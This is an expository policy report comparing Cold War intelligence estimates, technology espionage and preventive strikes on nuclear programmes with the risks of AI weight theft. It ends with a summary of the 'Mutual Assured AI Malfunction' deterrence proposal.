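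On 21 September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and expected no marked increase for some months. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put missiles. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50 in mid-1961, rising to 250 by mid-1963. The Soviets had four launchers in mid-1961, so even the lower estimate was too high, but the forecast for 1963 was right.

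The United States took nearly four years to correct its overestimate of Soviet missiles. Fallout had confirmed the Soviet atomic test within three weeks, but to show that the Soviets did not have hundreds of missiles, the Americans had to photograph most of the places where the missiles might be. Satellites could not show that a rival lacks a stolen AI model, because they can photograph a data centre but not what runs inside it.

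### Sputnik

Sputnik is a different kind of case because the report was true, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite pass overhead. People disagreed about what the launch meant. It showed that the Soviets had a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans also concluded that the Soviets already had such missiles ready to fire, or had better science and schools, but the launch did not prove either. The launch is now the standard comparison for a technological shock, and commentators called the release of DeepSeek's R1 a "Sputnik moment".

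Eisenhower tried to calm the public by saying that the Soviets had merely put "one small ball in the air", but his popularity fell sharply (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He had reasons for calm that he could not make public, including the secret U-2 spy plane and the United States' own wish to fly spy satellites. Within days of the Sputnik launch, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told him that the Soviets might have done the United States a good turn by establishing that satellites could pass freely over other nations.

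As talk of a missile gap grew in 1958, Eisenhower asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the forecasts had assumed a second factory and production rates that turned out to be wrong. When Senator Symington brought Eisenhower a letter about the missile gap that August, the president replied only that the senator's sources could not know everything. Symington and other critics, who had mostly seen Air Force figures, thought Eisenhower was either deceived or incompetent.

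Eisenhower turned out to be right to doubt the missile gap, but he did not have proof. Even the CIA was forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles as late as August 1960, and his confidence came largely from having seen the bomber gap prove false.

In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts appointed by Eisenhower, gave him a secret report warning that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this, including the shelters, but the report leaked within weeks and added to the alarm. According to Kaplan, the committee had no way of knowing how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

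Eisenhower did agree to many other measures. In 1958 his administration created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund risky military research and NASA to run a civilian space programme. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that the government started or accelerated at the same time. The United States also put medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

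The civilian programmes proved useful for reasons that had little to do with the number of Soviet missiles. More students went to university, and ARPA later paid for the network that grew into the internet.

The United States did not cut its missile programmes when the missile gap turned out not to exist. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap, and in March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build land-based missiles faster. The September estimate did not reverse these plans. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 missile submarines. The Air Force had wanted many more Minutemen, so the better intelligence may have helped McNamara to set a limit.

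### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear about a ten-year computer project, which began the following year. Its "fifth generation" computers would use formal logic to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, with many processors working at once. The alarm abroad was about a plan, since nobody had built such a machine. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation on the project's own website, reports that visiting government delegations concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. In a 1983 book, the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States was losing an industrial war.

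DARPA, formerly ARPA, started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. About two dozen American companies pooled their research in a new consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Britain set up the Alvey programme, with £350 million over five years, and in 1984 the European Community began ESPRIT, whose first phase cost about 1.5 billion ecus, then the Community's unit of account. Industry paid part of the cost of both programmes. Japan had spent a little less than 57 billion yen, or about $320 million, by the time its project closed completely in 1994, according to the encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*. Strategic Computing, which was meant as a response to the Japanese project, cost about three times as much.

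*Project START*, an article in the journal of the main American computing society, describes the consortium, Alvey and ESPRIT as responses to Japan. The link to Japan is less direct for DARPA, whose managers wanted smarter weapons and faster computers anyway. Japan's project gave them a good argument to use with Congress.

The Japanese engineers built working parallel computers and the software to run them. But ordinary processors were improving so quickly that there was little demand for specialised machines, and logic programming never became a major commercial technology. The government announced at a conference in June 1992 that it would make all the results public, according to a Korean assessment, *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (Hwang, 1992). A New York Times article, reproduced by San José State University, said the project had one clear benefit in training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers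 in advanced computer science.

Under Strategic Computing, DARPA tried to build a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. None of them came close to the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. The agency cut back its AI work in the late 1980s because of these disappointing results and a tighter budget, not because the Japanese threat had faded. The programme's money did help to create a generation of parallel computers, and the military used planning software that grew out of the programme to schedule transport during the 1991 Gulf War.

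In Britain, Alvey ended after its five years and the government declined to pay for a successor on the same scale. ESPRIT continued until 1998. According to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, joint research by companies and universities became the standard way to organise publicly funded research in Europe. The evaluation has an obvious potential bias towards finding the project influential, but European governments did keep the method long after they had stopped worrying about Japanese computers. Japan also started a second ten-year programme, Real World Computing, with similar funding.

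### Costly mistake or prudent insurance

Defenders of the American response to the missile gap argue that before 1961 nobody could rule out a large Soviet missile force, and that waiting for proof might have been fatal. The submarines and underground silos were also useful whether or not the forecasts were right, because they made it much harder for an attacker to destroy the American deterrent in a single strike. The bombers were vulnerable because they were crowded onto a few dozen known bases.

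Critics point to the money spent and to the effect on the Soviet Union. Garthoff argued that the analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never asked whether American weapons might change them. The number of Soviet launchers levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965 and then rose steeply. By 1971 it had reached 1,450, the figure the Air Force had predicted for 1966. American forecasters missed this build-up too. The CIA acknowledged in *Soviet Strategic Force Development* that the estimates of the 1960s had failed to recognise how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

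This does not prove that the American build-up caused the Soviet one. Penkovsky had warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and the leaders who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 wanted stronger forces of every kind. But if the American build-up contributed at all, the comparison with insurance is misleading, because insurance is not supposed to make the loss more likely. In a speech in September 1967, McNamara said that the United States had needed to insure itself against a possible Soviet build-up, but that with more accurate information it would not have needed so large an arsenal.

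The research and education programmes are easier to defend. They cost less and threatened nobody, although some of the money went on machines that few people wanted. Their supporters could also justify them without citing the original alarm, which is one reason several lasted so long.

Military programmes also lasted because, by the time better evidence arrived, companies had contracts and the services had plans that depended on the weapons. Officials also tended to drop a wrong estimate but keep the belief behind it. When the CIA's economists disproved the bomber forecast, they and the Air Force still agreed that the Soviets wanted a force able to destroy the United States, so both readily accepted the missile forecast that replaced it. A government that speeds up its AI programme because of a report about a rival could repeat this pattern unless it decides at the start what evidence would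 lead it to slow down again.

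## Case history and statistics: what stolen technology was worth

During the Cold War, Soviet and East German spies stole Western technology on a scale that Western governments discovered only late. Those governments then argued more about how much the thefts had helped the Soviet bloc than about whether they had happened.

### The Farewell documents

In 1970 the KGB set up a department called Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. Its officers took advantage of that decade's friendlier relations with the West. Weiss reports in *Duping the Soviets* that about a third of a 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Weiss, who handled technology policy in the Nixon White House and later joined Reagan's National Security Council staff, suspected an organised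 programme, but intelligence officials told him and his few allies that there was no evidence of one.

The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Directorate T collected. He passed 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Directorate T officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained over 100 leads to the officers' recruits. They also showed that the officers had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what their superiors requested, including radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

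The CIA created a centre to track the loss of technology and sent its deputy director to brief allied governments in Europe. Those governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and sources, and France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. In Weiss's account, Directorate T's work in Europe collapsed. Reagan had signed a directive in January 1983 that made technology control central to economic policy towards Moscow. His administration also pressed its allies for stricter rules in CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their bans on exports to communist states.

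The export bans gave the communist states a reason to steal. When Nixon barred the sale of powerful computers in 1974, Soviet engineers had to design their own, and Directorate T had to supply what they could not design. East Germany also relied more on industrial espionage as the embargo tightened.

Despite this spying, the Soviet Union did not catch up with the West. Weiss wrote that in the early 1970s it trailed the West in computers and microelectronics by more than a decade. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the lag at 15 years. The stolen material may have kept the lag from growing further, but the Farewell documents recorded only what the KGB collected, so they could not show how Soviet factories used it.

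### Doctored goods and the Siberian pipeline

Vetrov's documents included a list of technology the KGB still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the United States supply that technology with hidden faults that would appear only later. Weiss thought the plan would work even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. Casey agreed. According to Weiss, the Soviets put altered computer chips in military equipment, installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and used defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory.

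In 2004 Thomas Reed, who had also served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, made the more dramatic claim in his memoirs that planted software had blown up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982 (The Moscow Times, *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*). He called it "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space" (quoted in The Moscow Times, *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way*).

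Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region at the time, called this rubbish. He said a pipeline had exploded because of poor construction, according to The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. A KGB officer had good reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. But Weiss, who proposed the operation and was proud of it, mentioned faulty turbines and no explosion. The National Security Archive asked the US government for records of the event, according to *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) on its blog, Unredacted. No published document or satellite record has confirmed Reed's version, so the explosion is not proof that this kind of sabotage works. The claim that the CIA planted faulty goods is more credible, though it too comes mainly from people who took part.

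An AI developer could use the same trick on a customer it suspects of distillation by sending back subtly wrong answers, but it can't alter weights that a thief has already copied.

### Toshiba and the Soviet submarines

The Soviet Union also bought technology it was not allowed to have. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, agreed to sell the Soviets four machines for cutting ship propellers. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to find. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* describes machines two storeys high, each weighing over 220 tonnes, that could shape propellers 30 feet across. They cost $17.4 million in total. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler model, for a civilian plant. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine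 later sold the Soviets four smaller machines.

An employee of a Japanese trading company that helped arrange the sale reported it to CoCom at the end of 1985, and the sale became a public scandal in 1987. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban all Toshiba imports for two to five years, and Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency trip to Washington to argue against the ban. He found the atmosphere "extremely severe", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

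The final law, passed in 1988, was much milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period, with exceptions. American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts had lobbied against the wider ban. Japan and Norway had meanwhile introduced heavier penalties and stricter licensing. In talking points preserved by the CIA, the US government called such changes the most effective way to prevent similar sales.

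How much the machines had helped the Soviet navy was disputed. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment of this type, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The company obviously wanted to look less guilty, but Norwegian police findings gave it some support. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that, according to the police, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Much of this machinery went to military plants. Congress punished the two companies whose part in the trade was discovered first. Soviet submarines had also started to become quieter in the late 1970s, before Toshiba's machines arrived. The sale was illegal and probably useful to the Soviet navy, but nobody could say how much of the improvement came from it.

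### The W-88 warhead

In 1995 a man approached the CIA with a secret Chinese document dated 1988. It contained details of the W-88, a compact American hydrogen warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, for reasons that remain unclear. The details were accurate enough to show that China had obtained some secret information, but the document did not show where that information had come from.

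Investigators at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, concentrated on Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the warhead. By 1996 their main suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born engineer at the laboratory who had travelled to China for conferences. The department had him dismissed in March 1999, two days after the New York Times reported on the investigation without naming him.

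A House committee under Christopher Cox published its report in May. The Cox Report said that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and that the theft had given it design knowledge on a par with America's.

The intelligence agencies had released the main findings of their own, more cautious damage assessment on 21 April. They concluded that stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future nuclear weapons (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2000), but they did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints. "We can't determine how much they got," a senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999), which reported that China had also learned from the press, declassified American reports and its own research. An independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment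 and added that China still had major gaps in its weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Introductory Note From the Damage Assessment Review Panel*.

The two reports differed less on the theft than on its consequences. China had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, and President Clinton said that month that the country had increased its deployed nuclear threat only marginally in 15 years. The Cox Report focused mainly on what China could build with the stolen information.

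Investigators found no evidence that Lee had given the W-88 design to anyone. They did find that he had copied secret weapons codes to an unsecured computer and to portable tapes, some of which they never recovered. A grand jury indicted him on 59 counts in December 1999, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. During the bail hearings, an FBI agent admitted that some of his earlier testimony about Lee had been wrong. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information and went free. The judge, James Parker, apologised to him in court.

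Several hundred offices and contractors had received the kind of information in the Chinese document, but the FBI did not widen its search to them until September 1999, after three years of focusing on Lee and his laboratory. A Justice Department review concluded that the Energy Department's original inquiry had been deeply flawed and that the FBI had relied on it without checking. Nobody has been charged with passing the W-88 design to China. If the source was someone other than Lee, the narrow investigation protected that person. Asian American academic groups called on scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories, and in 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press.

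Congress responded to the security failures in October 1999 by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency within the Energy Department, to run the weapons laboratories. This was a safer response than the prosecution because it did not depend on who had leaked the design. Lee had moved secret codes to an open computer, which was a security failure whether or not he was a spy. But a new agency did not guarantee better security. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at one of its uranium plants, and in 2014 a panel appointed by Congress judged the reorganisation a failure.

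Investigators of an AI theft could easily make the same mistake. A frontier model's weights may be stored in data centres run by several companies, so finding that a rival has a copy would not show which company had leaked it.

### What East Germany gained

Case histories cannot show how a thief would have fared without stealing, but economists have estimated this for East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall, and Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what the information was worth.

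The study matched 151,627 items of stolen information to 16 industries, using keywords that Stasi evaluators had attached to each item. It then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. It tested whether industries that received more stolen information over three years, relative to their output, closed more of the gap with the West in the next three. The test allowed for the initial gap, each side's own research (measured by patent applications), and lasting differences between industries.

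In the main estimate of Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 draft, each additional item per million euros of output was associated with a fall of about 4.9 percentage points in the productivity gap, measured in logarithms (a coefficient of –0.049). The flow of information typically varied by 1.4 items (one standard deviation), which corresponds to a fall of 6.9 points (1.4 × 4.9). The published version has a slightly higher figure of 7.3, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

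The Stasi chose where to spy, and if it sent informants into industries that were about to catch up anyway, the spying would look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the calculation using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, and then using the loss of productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also found that the stolen information did not predict a narrowing of the gap between West Germany and 18 other countries that had not received it.

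One study concluded that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) put the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. That was a very good return for the Stasi's department for scientific and technical espionage, which had only about 260 full-time staff in 1988, not counting informants. It is more certain that East Germany gained than how much it gained. The study's 2017 draft had called the overall effect "quantitatively modest", and East German prices are hard to convert into Western ones.

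Even so, West German productivity was still almost three times East Germany's in 1989. In electronics, the Stasi's favourite target, it was about five times as high, and the draft estimated that it would have been more than six and a half times as high without the spying. Espionage also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that the programme ultimately failed because a country that spends its money on stealing technology falls behind in inventing it. The productivity figures suggest that her judgement was too harsh, at least for the years before 1989.

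The study also found that a small number of high-quality items produced most of the gains, so the number of stolen files is a poor guide to the damage. Industries that were already close to the Western level benefited most. The study found no effect on West German productivity growth, but East and West German firms hardly competed for the same customers. That result may not apply to AI, because AI companies do compete for customers and a military rival can do harm without selling anything.

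### Why stolen designs are hard to use

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more sceptical about what theft can achieve. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they compared Germany's attempt to match British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters, and argued that weapons have become so complex that copying them is now much harder, even with the help of the internet and hacking. By one estimate, China had stolen over 50 terabytes of data on American fighters, radars, missiles and engines.

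A country copying stolen technology first needs laboratories, test ranges and specialised factories. The Soviet Union obtained plans of the Concorde airliner, but its metallurgy was not good enough to reproduce the aircraft. The copying country also needs to know things that the engineers never wrote down. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), Gilli and Gilli gave the example of Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads. When the United States needed more of it in the 1990s, the people who had made it had retired or moved on, and relearning how to make it took more than a decade and cost $69 million.

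Tiny errors matter too, and jet engines are one example. In the interview *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent over $20 billion in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20, its main stealth fighter, which weakens the example, though the work took about four decades.

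Critics have questioned how widely the argument applies. Robert Farley pointed out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that Gilli and Gilli say little about the legal arms trade, in which sellers often help buyers set up production, passing on skills that a hacker cannot steal. Rivals also don't have to copy the most complex weapon. Gady noted that an anti-ship missile costs at most a little over a million dollars, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost more than $13 billion.

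Gilli and Gilli agree with the East German study that stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. Otherwise the two studies measure different things. Copying part of a Western process makes a factory somewhat more productive, but a fighter with a nearly adequate engine may be useless.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, took the point about unwritten know-how further. They call it tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pass on by working together. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons and interviews with designers, they argued that the world would partly lose the ability to make bombs if everyone stopped designing them and no new generation learned how. Later designers would have to go through something like the original invention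 again, even if they had the old documents. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding in 1947 to build one. Klaus Fuchs's documents likewise saved the Soviets only a year or two.

An American experiment suggests the opposite. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable. But they did not have to produce the plutonium or build the device, the steps that require much of the unwritten skill.

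### Whether this applies to model weights

The argument from unwritten know-how mostly does not apply to using a stolen model. Engineers with a stolen blueprint still have to build the product and may build it badly, whereas a model's weights are the finished product and can be copied exactly. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli counted software as another obstacle to copying an aircraft, because even 5.9 errors per 1,000 lines cause serious trouble in a program of millions of lines. Someone who copies a model's weights does not have to write or debug the model again. The copy has the original's flaws, but the developer was already selling the model with them.

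Stolen weights are therefore more like Toshiba's milling machines than like the plans of the Concorde. The Soviets could cut propellers with the machines without knowing how to build them. Besides chips, the thief needs software that spreads the model across many of them, and may have to adapt the model if the developer designed it for a different kind of chip. That takes skill, but Chinese companies already run very large models of their own and much of the software is public, so the work would probably take them weeks rather than years. A state with no AI industry would find it harder, though it could hire people who know how.

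The argument is much stronger when the thief wants to build the next model. The missing knowledge includes how the developer chose and ordered the training data, and which experiments failed. Some of this is in files that a spy could also take. The rest is judgement that researchers acquire over many training runs, such as the ability to tell whether a run that is going badly will recover. A thief without that judgement is like the American engineers who had samples of Fogbank but could not make more.

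Chinese developers, however, are much closer to the frontier than East German electronics firms were. They already train good models, and according to both studies, capable thieves benefit most from stealing a few missing details. They also have less to gain in total, because they are only about seven months behind. A short description of a new training method might be worth more to them in the long run than a model's weights, because it would still help with later models.

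A stolen model also differs from a stolen machine in that it can answer questions. A model that writes code and helps with AI research could assist the thief's engineers with skills that the weights do not reveal. It could also produce unlimited training examples for a successor, and the developer could not stop this by closing an account. Nobody has measured how much of a developer's unwritten know-how a thief could recover this way. Models are trained mostly on public text, so a stolen one may contain little information about how its developer trained it. But the better models become at AI research, the less a thief will depend on people who gained their expertise elsewhere.

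## Comparative studies: attacks on rival weapons programmes, and the proposal to do the same with AI

A government that expects a rival to gain a dangerous weapon can try to destroy the rival's weapons programme first. States have attacked nuclear programmes often enough for political scientists to compare the cases. In 2025 three American authors proposed that the threat of similar attacks could stop any country from seeking dominance through AI.

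### When states attack nuclear programmes

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting cases in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers the years 1941 to 2000. They counted a state's use of force against nuclear facilities as an attack if it aimed to delay another country's bomb. They also recorded every case they could find in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. That list is probably incomplete, because governments seldom admit to plans they have dropped.

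Fuhrmann later described the cases one by one in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. He counted more than a dozen attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars that had already begun. He also named about ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's programme but didn't. For example, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India dropped it at the last minute. The table lists some of the best-known cases and adds the 2025 attack on Iran.

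| Years | Attacker and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies, German-occupied Norway | No | Repeated raids delayed production of heavy water |
| 1963–64 | United States, China | No | No attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Yes | No attack |
| 1981 | Israel, Iraq | No | Aircraft destroyed a reactor |
| 1982–84 | India, Pakistan | No | No attack |
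| 1991 | United States, Iraq | No | Bombs wrecked some sites and missed others |
| 1991 | Iraq, Israel | Yes | Missiles missed the reactor |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea | No | No attack, and a temporary deal |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria | No | Aircraft wrecked an unfinished reactor |
| 2025 | Israel and United States, Iran | No | Extent of the damage unclear |

States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly authoritarian, or if the two countries had very different foreign policies. For past violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported an estimate of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which is almost three standard errors from zero and so unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers reran the code on the same data in 2020 and got the same figure, but they did not test whether it changes under different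 assumptions.

An earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Fuhrmann's individual cases suggest otherwise. George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", and Indian officials worried that the world would condemn a raid on Pakistan. Attacks are so rare that a statistical test could easily miss such an effect. These fears may also matter mainly when a government that already feels threatened enough to plan an attack decides whether to order it.

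In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than press coverage suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with Iran. Both countries attacked Iran in June 2025. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the case fits the finding about past conflict, but the forecast did not allow for relations getting that much worse.

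The same two researchers studied whether attacks worked, using 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks had less effect, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is when they are hardest to justify under international law.

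### China, 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", one of his advisers recalled. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to show how far he went in trying to prevent it. Kennedy raised the subject with Khrushchev in June 1961 and later sought joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev refused. American officials then started contingency plans for air attacks without Soviet help and, after talks in 1963 with General Chiang Ching-kuo of Taiwan, began to favour covert options, including a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

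Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But the papers show that Bundy had passed Kennedy's instructions to the CIA and sounded out Soviet diplomats. The National Security Archive's (2001) announcement of the findings described bombing and covert paramilitary operations as options that the president and his top advisers had considered.

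Robert Johnson, a State Department official, produced the first thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change in late 1963. He concluded that it would not threaten major American interests or alter the balance of power in East Asia. He expected China to keep probing borders and supporting revolutions much as before, and advised that "present policies require no change". The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. The article's title overstates the study's influence. Bundy was still attracted to the use of force after reading it, and President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy, had other reasons to hold back. He faced an election in November 1964, and the Soviets still would not take part.

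China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's first bomb had, and were startled that it used enriched uranium. An American raid based on their estimates might have concentrated on the wrong plants. After the test, senior officials ruled out an attack unless China first committed a major act of aggression. They watched the programme and tried to slow it with trade controls.

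### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that international inspectors monitored. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and there would have been another Holocaust.

For years many people considered the raid on Osirak a clear success. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubted that it had substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, although it also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. That programme was grossly inefficient,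 but Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991.

Israel gained something from the raid, because France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards and Iraq lost a reactor it could have used for training. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived, and Iraqis who worked on the later programme might prefer to describe it as a response to Israel. But the raid did not end Iraq's interest in a bomb, and it led Iraq to hide its work, which made the programme harder to follow. In 1991 American bombers missed several nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed.

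In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state with a small programme may find it too expensive to start again, but one that already knows how to produce bomb material can rebuild quickly, and the attack may persuade its leaders that they need the bomb after all. She called this only a plausible hypothesis, because the long-term result also depends on how threatened the state feels by its neighbours and rivals.

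### Stuxnet and the attacks on Iran

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and journalists and experts have generally attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have wrecked about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The attack shows that a state can secretly damage a well-guarded programme without starting a war, but it doesn't show that such damage can stop a determined government.

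Iran later tried to deter an attack by pointing out how close it was to having a bomb, which probably had the opposite effect. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) notes that Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and that a broader campaign began in 2026. Three months after the June attack, Eisenstadt (2025) wrote in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* that the damage was unclear. He noted fears that the attack would strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb, but thought it could also help the case of those who preferred to keep the option open without building one. The Stimson Center cited unconfirmed accounts that the 2026 campaign hit the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation and an explosives test site. Neither source establishes how many months or years Iran lost.

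Israel also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Researchers writing for Georgia Tech found that killing scientists may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make the country want the bomb more.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied the idea of preventive attack to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data. They were most concerned about the point at which AI systems could do AI research without human help. If that made research only ten times faster, a country could make a decade of progress in a year. Its rivals would then face either a state with overwhelming power or an AI that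 nobody controlled.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that rivals would sabotage the project before this could happen. If every government knows that, none has much reason to try. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. In their view, it already describes relations between the United States and China, although governments would have to work to keep it stable.

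They described a ladder of possible actions, from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To prevent accidents, they wanted governments to tell each other what the steps are, build large data centres away from cities, keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and allow some inspection. They expected the stand-off to delay superintelligence while states worked out how to develop it more safely, but did not want the stand-off to last for decades.

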